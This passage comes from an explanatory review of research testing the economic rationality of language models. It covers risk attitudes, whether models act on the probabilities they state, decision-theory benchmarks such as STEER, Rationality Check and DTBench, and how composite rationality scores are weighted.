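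Payne's results also help explain why Ge and colleagues found reasoning models so close to *economicus*. The gambles Ge and colleagues used gave only sums of money and probabilities, much like Payne's mathematical versions. When Payne added a story, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning changed their choices almost as much as the other models did. A model may therefore maximise expected value when a question looks like arithmetic and behave differently when the same numbers appear in a story.

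Fitting prospect theory's parameters does not settle how GPT-5.1's choices differ from people's, because the estimates can depend on which version of the theory is used. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions to the same choices, and both fitted about equally well. In one, the curvature parameter was 0.87 for both people and GPT-5.1, where 1 means risk neutrality, and the two differed mainly in how decisively they chose. In the other, the parameter for people was 0.04, which would mean extreme risk aversion.

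### Risk attitudes in token probabilities

A tester can also measure risk attitudes in models that answer immediately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gave twelve models without reasoning pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and had them answer with one letter. For open models, the researchers read the scores behind the letters directly instead of drawing repeated answers. They asked about each pair in both orders to cancel position bias and fitted the utility function

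*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return and *σ* the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive *β* means that the model is risk averse.

Every model had a positive *β*, but the largest was almost four times the smallest. One portfolio might have a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and another a return of 11 percent and a standard deviation of 25. The second returns 3 points more, but its *σ*² + *μ*² is 746, compared with 164 for the first, so it is the better choice only if *β* is below 3/582, or about 0.005. According to the fitted values, GPT-4o would choose the safer portfolio and GPT-4o mini the riskier one, although they come from the same developer.

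| Model | Risk aversion *β* | Transitivity | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
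| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.994 | 0.824 |

All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and most had few preference cycles. The last column measures the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, clearly worse than both, is added. This is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. A score of 1 means that the odds did not change, and for a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that they changed about fifteenfold. The low scores suggest that, although models rank portfolios fairly reliably, the strength of their preferences depends on which other portfolios are offered. For close choices,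 the ranking could also change.

### Whether maximising expected money is rational

The four axioms require some utility function but leave its shape open, so a chooser can satisfy them without maximising expected money. If utility rises in proportion to money, the chooser is risk neutral. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the chooser is risk averse, and if it adds more, the chooser is risk seeking. Tak and colleagues say that expected utility theory prescribes maximising expected gains, but that is true only in the risk-neutral case.

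The distinction matters for advice because opposite recommendations can both satisfy all four axioms. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet all their savings on a game that doubles the money with 60 percent probability and otherwise loses it all. An adviser who maximises expected money recommends betting every time, while another adviser, who also satisfies the axioms, recommends never playing. After ten rounds of betting, the expected result is about six times the original savings, but there is a 99.4 percent chance of having nothing.

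When a prompt tells a model to maximise its monetary gain, departures from expected value are mistakes. Without that instruction, they may reflect a different attitude to risk, so *economicus* is a poor definition of rationality, even though it describes well how many reasoning models choose between simple gambles.

Risk aversion is hard to detect when the stakes are small. For someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion, a coin flip for $210 is worth $104.89, only 11 cents less than its expected value. A coin flip for $100,000 is worth about $36,600 instead of $50,000. In Tak and colleagues' experiment, the alternative to each gamble was a sure sum of at most $100, so a cautious investor with ordinary savings would have made almost the same choices as the model. The portfolio experiment, in which every model was risk averse, concerned a year's investments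 and used models without reasoning. The two results therefore do not conflict, but they do not show whether reasoning or the size of the stakes explains the difference.

Changes that should not matter to anyone give better evidence of consistency. Swapping the order of two gambles leaves the money and the probabilities unchanged, so no utility function for money can explain a strict preference that depends on the order. The leading reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested were nearly unaffected by order, which supports the claim that they are more consistent than conversational models, whatever their risk attitude. Ge and colleagues' framing score is less useful because it counts a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when the gains become losses of the same size. A risk-neutral chooser does that, but someone who is risk averse throughout may prefer the safer option both times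 without violating any axiom.

Developers can also train a model to have a particular risk attitude. The portfolio study trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, one almost risk neutral and one moderately risk averse, and the model's choices matched both closely. The risk-averse version would be better for a client who wants a cautious adviser, even though it would score as less rational in a comparison with *economicus*.

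## Whether a model acts on the probabilities it states

A model can give probabilities that add up to 100 percent, rank outcomes without a cycle, and still recommend treatment whenever a patient's description contains an alarming word. If someone asks it how likely a disease is in one session and whether to treat in another, its recommendation need not depend on the probability it stated. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs. Another of their standards is use, which roughly means that a belief should guide what the model does.

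### A treatment worth giving above 30 percent

Suppose that leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of 7, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 3, and correct decisions have no loss. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *p*) with treatment and 7*p* without it. Treatment is therefore better when *p* is above 3/(3 + 7), or 30 percent.

If a model gives a probability of 20 percent and treats, the expected cost is 2.4, compared with 1.4 for not treating. If it gives 40 percent and does not treat, the expected cost is 2.8, compared with 1.8 for treating. Both choices are mistakes if the prompt stated the costs.

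If the prompt didn't specify how bad each error is, each choice could be reasonable on its own. Treating at a 20 percent probability of disease makes sense if missing the disease is at least four times as bad as treating needlessly, and withholding treatment at 40 percent makes sense if it is at most one and a half times as bad. These conditions can't both hold, so a model that makes both choices can't be weighing the two errors consistently. The same is true whenever a model treats one patient but not another who, by its own estimate, is more likely to have the disease.

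A utility function fits this pair of choices only if it makes treatment harmful to the sick and helpful to the healthy. If the model also treats at 60 percent, even that kind of function does not fit. The difference in expected utility between two actions changes linearly with the probability, so the better action can switch only once as the probability rises.

Real patients also differ in ways, such as allergies, that affect how much harm a wrong decision would do, and a model's choices may be partly random. Testers therefore look for patterns across many cases.

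### Four diagnosis tasks

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), later retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for such patterns in medical diagnosis. The tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two used patient data, and the others used probability models built by a pediatrician. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

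The researchers described the patient to the model and asked for the probability of the condition. In a separate session, they gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They recorded each decision as yes, no or defer, and made no assumption about how the model weighed different errors.

The main test is whether the stated probability includes all the information about the diagnosis that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model states a 30 percent probability of disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. If it answers yes for 20 of the sick patients and only 7 of the 70 healthy ones, it must have distinguished them using information that its stated probability leaves out. No rational agent that believed the probability was 30 percent in every case could do this, whatever its utilities. The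 argument still holds if the agent chooses with some random noise or distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To show how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted each decision from the stated probability, then added the true diagnosis as a second predictor and measured how much the prediction error fell. A negative figure means adding the diagnosis made the predictions slightly worse.

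| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

When GPT-5 reasoned more, its stated probabilities explained its decisions more fully on every task. For the other two models, the effect of more reasoning was not consistent across tasks.

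The researchers also checked whether a model said yes more often, relative to no, as its stated probability rose. A model that tended to treat at 20 percent but not at 40 would fail this check. Only Llama-4 Scout on diabetes had statistically significant violations. Decisions to defer were more erratic, except in GPT-5 with high reasoning, which had no significant violations of any kind.

Together, these results suggest that the stated probabilities guide the decisions but are imprecise. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model's underlying estimate is 30 percent but it says 20 in one session and 40 in another, its decision may follow the estimate more closely than either stated number. The true diagnosis would then help predict the decision even if the model concealed nothing.

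Yamin and colleagues found that the diagnosis still improved predictions in 12 of the 16 cases after they controlled for the patient's description. They read this as further inconsistency, but it more likely means that their analysis did not capture everything in the description. The model had only the description to work from, so the diagnosis should add nothing once a statistical analysis fully accounts for it.

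The models that did best on these tests did not always do best on a separate check of whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. This supports treating acting on stated probabilities as a different property from stating consistent ones.

### Models that bet on their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine programming contracts. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. On average, a model could complete half of the contracts. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result before the next offer.

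Every model was overconfident, and many accepted contracts they should have declined. Barkan and colleagues still found the decisions approximately rational given the models' stated chances of success. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80 percent and accepts a contract is acting consistently, even if its real chance is 50 percent.

To test this, the researchers grouped the contracts by how much money the model had made so far. In each group, they found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and it matched nearly all the decisions. This match rate needs to be compared with a baseline, because a model that ignored its own estimates and accepted 95 percent of contracts at random would match a threshold of zero in 95 percent of its decisions. Fitting a separate threshold to each group also raises the match rate.

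Barkan and colleagues then used the thresholds to calculate a utility function for each model. Utility always rose with money, which they took as a sign of rationality, but their method guarantees that result. At a threshold *p*, the model is indifferent, so *p* times the utility gained by winning a dollar equals (1 − *p*) times the utility lost by losing one. If losing a dollar lowers utility, winning one must raise it, whatever the threshold.

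They also concluded that the models were risk averse, since the thresholds were above 50 percent. But the prompt told the models to decline any contract they were not confident of completing, so the high thresholds may reflect that instruction instead.

### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious difference is that Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in one reply, with the probability first. A model that has just written "80%" generates its decision with that number already in the text, which makes consistency easier. In the diagnosis tasks, the two answers came from separate sessions, so random variation between sessions could make them inconsistent. The contracts also had stated payoffs, while the diagnosis prompt did not specify how bad each error was.

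The diagnosis test was also stricter, because a threshold can match most decisions even if the stated probability leaves out relevant information. Barkan and colleagues did not report whether a model's actual ability to do a task predicted its decision better than its stated chance of success alone. The two studies' results largely agree where their tests were similar, on whether models are more willing to act when they state a higher probability.

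Other experiments have found wider gaps between what models state and how they act. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that models' stated beliefs and chosen moves can disagree in a game with hidden information. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a model given more evidence committed to an answer 48 percentage points more often, but its stated probability moved only about 3 points further from 50 percent.

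Such a swing can be rational, since a model with a threshold of 52 percent will change its decision every time its probability moves from 50 to 53 percent. A more troubling result from the same work is that six open models, deciding whether to answer questions that were sometimes unanswerable, made the right decision only 68 percent of the time. Applying a threshold to their own stated probabilities would have raised this to 84 percent. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best threshold afterwards, but the models evidently had useful information that they did not use well in their decisions.

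### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a stated probability as one noisy sign of an underlying belief. They asked nine models for 16 separate outputs on each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

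For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability provided more than 90 percent of this predictive power. A stated probability can therefore predict a model's decisions well even if it fails the stricter test in the diagnosis study.

A model that acts only when its stated probability is above 50 percent is predictable, but it isn't following instructions if the user asked it to act above 20 percent. Smolin and Wilder tested whether models follow such instructions by describing the same decision in three ways. They asked the model to act above a 20 percent probability, told it that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise. All three imply a 20 percent threshold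 for anyone who maximises expected points.

GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. Weaker models used different thresholds for different versions and often required a higher probability before betting. Risk aversion could explain the higher requirement.

### Decisions with unstated costs

When nobody tells a model how serious each kind of error is, its own assumptions can matter as much as its probabilities. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended emergency care in only 48 percent of clear emergencies. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service. Its stated probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well, so poor diagnosis was unlikely to be the main reason for the missed emergencies.

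When researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies correctly referred rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the referral threshold would normally increase both. A high threshold alone therefore can't explain the service's original decisions, and the researchers suggest that it may not have followed one consistent utility function. But they could not reproduce the service's exact configuration, so its hidden instructions may also have influenced its decisions.

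Models vary in how well they adopt costs stated in the prompt. GPT-5.4 followed them closely, while Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the costs were very unequal. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, and found that all the models struggled to adopt stated costs or to describe the costs that best explained their decisions.

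### Whether asking for a probability changes the decision

Experiments have shown that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next. The same could happen with a language model, especially if its stated probability is still in its context when it decides. Consistent answers would then show that the model can match a decision to a probability it has just stated, but not that it would have acted on that probability if it hadn't been asked to state it.

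Separate sessions avoid this problem, but they can reach different estimates of the same case, so a decision from one may conflict with a probability from another even if each session is consistent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times without asking them to settle on a number, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

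A better design is to copy one piece of reasoning into two sessions, then ask for a probability in one and a decision in the other, so that neither answer can influence the other. When Smolin and Wilder did this, probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better than when they came from different pieces of reasoning. The reasoning prompt could still affect the decision, because it asked how likely the event was. A tester can check for this with control sessions that ask only for a decision.

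Researchers can also directly measure the effect of showing a model its stated probability when it makes a decision. One condition of the follow-up study on revealed preferences did this by adding the probability the model had given in a separate session to the decision prompt. If decisions become more consistent with the probabilities when the number is visible, the model can use the number but does not reliably do so without being shown it.

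### Echenique and Saito's axiom

Another approach is to infer a model's beliefs from what it buys. Suppose a model divides its money between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. In week one, rain tickets cost 2 and dry tickets cost 1, and the model buys 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. In week two, both cost 1, and it buys 5 rain tickets and 7 dry ones. The two choices are about different days with the same chance of rain.

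Some utility function over bundles of tickets fits these purchases. In week two, the model spent 12 when it could have bought the week-one bundle for 6, which reveals a preference for the week-two bundle. Week one doesn't reveal the opposite preference, because the model spent only 10 and the week-two bundle would have cost 17. The purchases therefore satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

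But if the model is risk neutral or risk averse, no fixed belief about the weather explains these purchases. Buying more rain tickets than dry ones at twice the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as a dry day, while buying more dry tickets at equal prices makes sense only if rain is no more likely than a dry day.

Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. The tester pairs larger holdings with smaller ones, so that each kind of ticket and each purchase appears as often among the larger holdings as among the smaller ones. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the larger holding by the price of the smaller, then multiplies the results. The axiom requires that the product never exceed 1. This means that once differences in likelihood and budget cancel out, the model must not systematically hold more of what costs more. *New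 developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), a survey by Echenique, calls this downward-sloping demand. In the example, the pairs are 4 rain tickets against 2 dry ones and 7 dry tickets against 5 rain ones, so the product is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, which violates the axiom.

The cancellation works because a buyer who maximises expected utility buys each ticket until its price is proportional to the probability that it pays out times the value of one more dollar in that event. The pairing removes the probabilities and the budget factors, leaving only the values of an extra dollar. For a risk-averse buyer, an extra dollar is worth no more at a larger holding than at a smaller one, so the product cannot exceed 1. Echenique and Saito also proved the converse, that if purchases satisfy the axiom, some probability distribution and risk-averse utility function together explain them.

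Andrews proposes a score for how closely purchases satisfy the axiom. The calculation multiplies the larger holding in every pair by a factor *e* and ignores any pair in which that holding is no longer the larger. The score is the highest *e*, up to 1, that leaves no violations. The example scores 5/7, or about 0.71, because multiplying by that factor makes the 7 dry tickets count as only 5.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) applied the axiom to people's investment choices, but as of August 2026 Andrews knew of no such test on a language model. The axiom rules out ambiguity aversion, but also valuing money more in events where it is needed more, which a user might want.

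The test never asks for a probability, so being asked for one cannot influence the model's purchases. But the test alone can't show whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. A tester would have to ask for those probabilities separately and compare them with the beliefs implied by the purchases. In the example, the week-one purchase implies a belief that the chance of rain is at least two-thirds, so a model that separately said 40 percent would not be acting on its stated probability.

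## Tests with correct answers and combined scores

In many tests of rationality, the model answers problems from decision theory or economics, and a tester marks its answers against a key. A correct answer shows that the model can apply the theory to a problem, but the model's own choices may still violate the theory.

Suppose a tester says that Ana's preferences are transitive and that she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, then asks whether she prefers tea or juice. A model might correctly answer "tea" but, when offered the same drinks two at a time in separate sessions, choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, which is a preference cycle. Another model might get the question about Ana wrong but always choose the drink whose name comes first in the alphabet. Its choices would be transitive even though it can't apply the rule.

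Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a related gap in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In one game, a model had 50 rounds to choose among buttons that gave random rewards, some better on average than others. A player has to try each button a few times to find the best one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. When it was correct, they still chose the greedy action, meaning the button with the best results so far, 64 percent of the time. With ten buttons, the two larger models never tried about a third of them. Training the models on the rewards they earned narrowed the gap.

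The Gemma 2 models were small (at most 27 billion parameters), but later work points to a similar problem. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied models moving through simple grid worlds described in text in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They estimated what each model believed about its surroundings and concluded that some failures came from how the models turned information into action rather than from missing information.

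### STEER's 64 elements

*STEER* (Systematic and Tuneable Evaluation of Economic Rationality), by Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), was the most systematic early exam. It divides rational decision-making into 64 "elements" in four groups: basic skills such as arithmetic and logic, decisions by a single agent, decisions whose results depend on other agents, and decisions on behalf of others. One element is avoiding the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of money already spent on it. Another is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

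The researchers wrote templates for 49 of the elements, each with instructions and an example question. From these, they used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions across subject areas and difficulty levels (called "grades"). A program removed badly formatted questions, and two people checked a random tenth of the rest and judged 98.5 percent valid.

Raman and colleagues tested 14 models. Newer models have long since overtaken all of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which had also written the questions, did best with 64 percent correct, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo with 62 percent. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did well on easy questions but fell to the level of guessing from grade 9 onward, where many questions required reasoning about other players' strategies.

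Because some elements depend on others, a tester can trace a failure back to a missing skill. These dependencies can also expose faults in the test. Models did better at finding Nash equilibria than at repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never best, a skill that finding an equilibrium can require. The researchers concluded that too few of the games in their equilibrium questions required this skill.

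They also chose risk neutrality as the attitude to risk that the answer key treats as correct. They used it as a simple reference point and acknowledged that it is not right for every circumstance. A consistently risk-averse model can therefore lose marks.

### A report card for each user

STEER presents its results as a report card, which users can adapt by selecting the elements, subject areas, grades and scoring measure. For example, a user could assess only single-agent decisions in medicine. Leaving out an element is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Users can also score a model higher for making the same mistakes as people, which would suit someone who wants to simulate human behaviour.

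Raman and colleagues accept that, because of this flexibility, there is no correct way to compare two different report cards, and therefore no overall ranking of models. Even on the full set of questions, the ranking can depend on the scoring measure. Falcon 7B Instruct answered 23.5 percent of the questions correctly and Llama 13B 20.5 percent, but Llama scored higher on a measure that adjusts each element for how easy its questions are to guess.

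A successor, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), covers the economics of supply and demand. It defined 58 more elements and tested 27 models. The researchers wrote question templates by hand and had a language model rewrite them for new subjects. A program then inserted random numbers and calculated the answers. Anyone can therefore generate fresh questions, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising old ones.

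Models still took a shortcut when questions used new numbers. When a question asked how much labour or capital would maximise profit, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could put each listed option into the profit formula and choose the one that gave the highest profit. The researchers spot-checked some of these two models' correct answers, and all of them used this method. When the researchers hid the options until GPT-4o had finished reasoning, its accuracy fell from 33.2 percent to 27.1 percent, which is about two points above guessing. None of the models tested without any options got more than 10 percent right.

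Trying each option is a sensible way to answer a multiple-choice question, but a business owner deciding how much to invest has no list of four amounts to try. The score with visible options therefore overstates how useful the model would be. The researchers did not test o1-preview without the options, though this early reasoning model was the most accurate on every element they gave it.

### Questionnaires written for people

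Zhou and colleagues took most of their "Rationality Check!" benchmark from published studies of people. It covers six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality. In the first four, a model answers questionnaires and puzzles as a survey participant would. In the game theory domain, copies of the same model play each other, and the score measures how close their moves are to an equilibrium. The collective domain measures whether copies reach good joint outcomes and whether a group answers questions more accurately than an individual.

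The researchers tested 20 models, from the small ChatGLM2-6B to GPT-4o. Larger models generally scored higher. The most advanced did better than the average person on several reasoning tests, but in game theory only Google's text-bison beat the human average, scoring 0.78 out of 1 compared with 0.72. Nearly all the models beat people in games that reward cooperation and coordination, perhaps because the models' strategies were more stable.

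Models trained to reason before answering did not always score higher. In cognitive science, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.77, above GPT-4o's 0.68. But DeepSeek R1 scored 0.75, slightly below DeepSeek V3, which does not reason first and scored 0.79.

It is unclear what some of these scores measure. In the self-reflection questionnaire, a model earns a higher rationality score by agreeing with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings". Because the model is prompted to act like a survey participant, its answer may describe an imagined person. Even a truthful answer would not show whether the model's beliefs or choices are consistent.

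The scoring also rewards caution in some places and risk-taking in another. On the risk questionnaires, a model scores as more rational if it is less willing to take risks. Another question offers a 50 percent chance of winning $80 and a 50 percent chance of losing $50. There, a model scores as more rational if it is less loss averse, which favours taking the bet. A person could reasonably avoid dangerous sports and accept this bet, so the two rules don't strictly conflict. But a model that becomes more cautious in general will gain points on the questionnaires and lose them on the bet, and the average will hide the change.

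Another problem is that models may have been trained on the questions and answers from well-known tests, which is called contamination. Zhou and colleagues checked for it by changing names and numbers in three popular tests and giving eight models both the original and changed versions. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on each version, and most of the other models' scores changed little. The researchers concluded that contamination had no significant effect.

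The check could have missed contamination. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the model must say how many days it took to cover half the lake. The answer is 47. Changing 48 to 24 makes the answer 23, but a model that has memorised the trick of subtracting one will still get it right. All the published scores are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the comparison used only 17 questions. If so, the largest change for any model was two questions, and a moderate effect of contamination could easily have gone unnoticed. The check also left out the self-report questionnaires, where a model could have learned which answers earn a high score.

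### Newcomb's problem and DTBench

Zhou and colleagues treat betrayal as the rational move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The standard argument is that a player does better by betraying, whatever the opponent does. Their published prompts for other games describe the opponent as another human player. If a prompt described the opponent as an exact copy of the model, decision theorists would disagree about the right answer, because the copy would almost certainly make the same choice as the model.

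The classic example of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed box. A player may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor put in the million only if it expected the player to take the closed box alone. According to evidential decision theory, the player should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, players who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000, so the player should take only the closed box. According to causal decision theory, the player should consider only what the choice causes. The money is already in the boxes, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, so the player should take both.

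DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) tests how models reason about decision theory problems. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created it, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark contains 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which do not.

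A capability question can have a correct answer even though experts disagree about which theory is right. For example, if a tester asks what causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, "take both boxes" is correct whether or not the theory is right. An attitude question might instead ask what the player should do. Epoch AI leaves the attitude questions out of the accuracy score but records how often a model's answers to them match evidential decision theory.

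Random guessing scores 40 percent on the capability questions, so 50 percent would be a poor score. A second expert checked every answer, and the benchmark's creators expect a perfect model to score close to 100 percent. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent correctly, which means about eight mistakes. The capability questions can therefore no longer clearly distinguish the best models. A high score shows that a model understands the theories, but not which one it would follow when making its own choices.

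### Training against copies of itself

A 2026 experiment showed that training can change a model's attitudes to these theories. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy received 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it received 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers told Kimi in the prompts that its opponent was another instance of the same model reading the same text.

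For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 attempts and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −1/15. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 16/15. Training therefore favours defection whenever the group contains both choices, even though all 16 attempts would score 1 each if they all cooperated and 0 each if they all defected.

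After this training, the researchers gave Kimi the attitude questions from DTBench. Twenty-four answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two switched the other way. The net change was about 32 percent of the answers that had agreed only with the evidential theory before training. When the researchers asked directly which decision theory is correct, Kimi named the causal theory 3.4 times as often as before.

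The new attitude was not consistent. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating with a copy was irrational, but afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 samples. Yet when asked whether an online community that generally favours cooperating with copies recommends irrational behaviour in this game, Kimi answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. If cooperating is irrational, a community that recommends it is recommending irrational behaviour.

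The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this similar to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. But the experiment is still good evidence that a model's answers to philosophical questions can change even when it has seen no new arguments. An attitude score may therefore reflect the rewards a model received in training more than any reasoning about which theory is right.

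"Rationality Check!" rewards defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the same training would probably raise a model's score on that test. Copies of the model would earn less when they played each other, so whether the training had made the model more rational would depend on the theory behind the score.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of scores from three benchmarks. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which tests how well a model judges arguments, has a weight of 60 percent. ACCoRD, the consistency test for conceptual questions, and DTBench's capability questions have weights of 20 percent each.

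LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts that take positions on topics such as philosophy or AI risk. Experts rated the arguments on seven dimensions, including strength, correctness and overall quality. A model rates the same arguments. According to Epoch AI, its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

This test measures agreement with expert judgement rather than with a known correct answer. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Four to six people independently rated a subset of about 50, and experts agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them. This supports using the ratings as a standard, but the experts could all miss the same flaw, and a model that noticed it would lose points.

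Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on LMCA. Perfect scores on the other two benchmarks would then give an index of

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Most of the gap between this score and the ceiling must come from judging arguments and staying consistent. If Opus 5 had scored 100 on DTBench, its weighted average on the other two benchmarks would have been 67, compared with a ceiling of about 89.

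The best scores had been rising by roughly the same amount each year since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues expected models to start nearing the maximum score on LMCA in about another year. They plan to add benchmarks, retire those that models have mastered and perhaps change the weights, so index scores from different years may not reflect the same mix of benchmarks.

### How the weights can decide the winner

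The choice of weights matters when two models have different strengths. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Model | LMCA | ACCoRD | DTBench | Index with 60/20/20 weights | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 95 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 95 | 70.0 | 76.7 |

Model A leads model B by one point with the published weights, but B leads by five with equal weights. A scores 10 points higher on LMCA and B scores 25 points higher on ACCoRD, so A leads overall only if LMCA has more than two and a half times the weight of ACCoRD. In the published index, LMCA has three times the weight.

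Both results are valid. Model A is better for grading arguments much as these experts would. Someone who plans to combine probabilities from many separate sessions should find Model B better, because its answers contradict each other less often. A one-point lead would in any case be smaller than the margin of error for Opus 5.

A benchmark's influence on a ranking also depends on how much the models' scores on it differ. The index sets random guessing at 0, so Fable 5's 98 percent on DTBench becomes about 97. A perfect score would raise Fable 5's overall index by less than one point. As long as the leading models all score nearly this high, DTBench will hardly affect their order, despite its 20 percent weight.

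### What one rationality score can mean

A single score would be easier to defend if the tests all measured one underlying trait. Zhou and colleagues found that models that scored high in one domain usually scored high in others, which fits that idea. Scores on the practical side of psychology, which includes controlling emotions, correlated much less with the rest. But the models ranged from very small ones to some of the most capable of their time, so differences in general ability could also explain why scores in most domains rose together.

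A combined score can also mix conflicting goals. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) points out that some studies of games define "good" performance as rational play and others as cooperation. A model cannot meet both standards in a prisoner's dilemma.

Fish and colleagues score different properties separately. In one of their tests, a model assigns tasks to workers when the most efficient assignment is not the most equal. The main score measures how the model trades efficiency against equality, and it has no correct value. A competency score measures how well the model does when given only one goal, and a reliability score measures how consistent its choices are.

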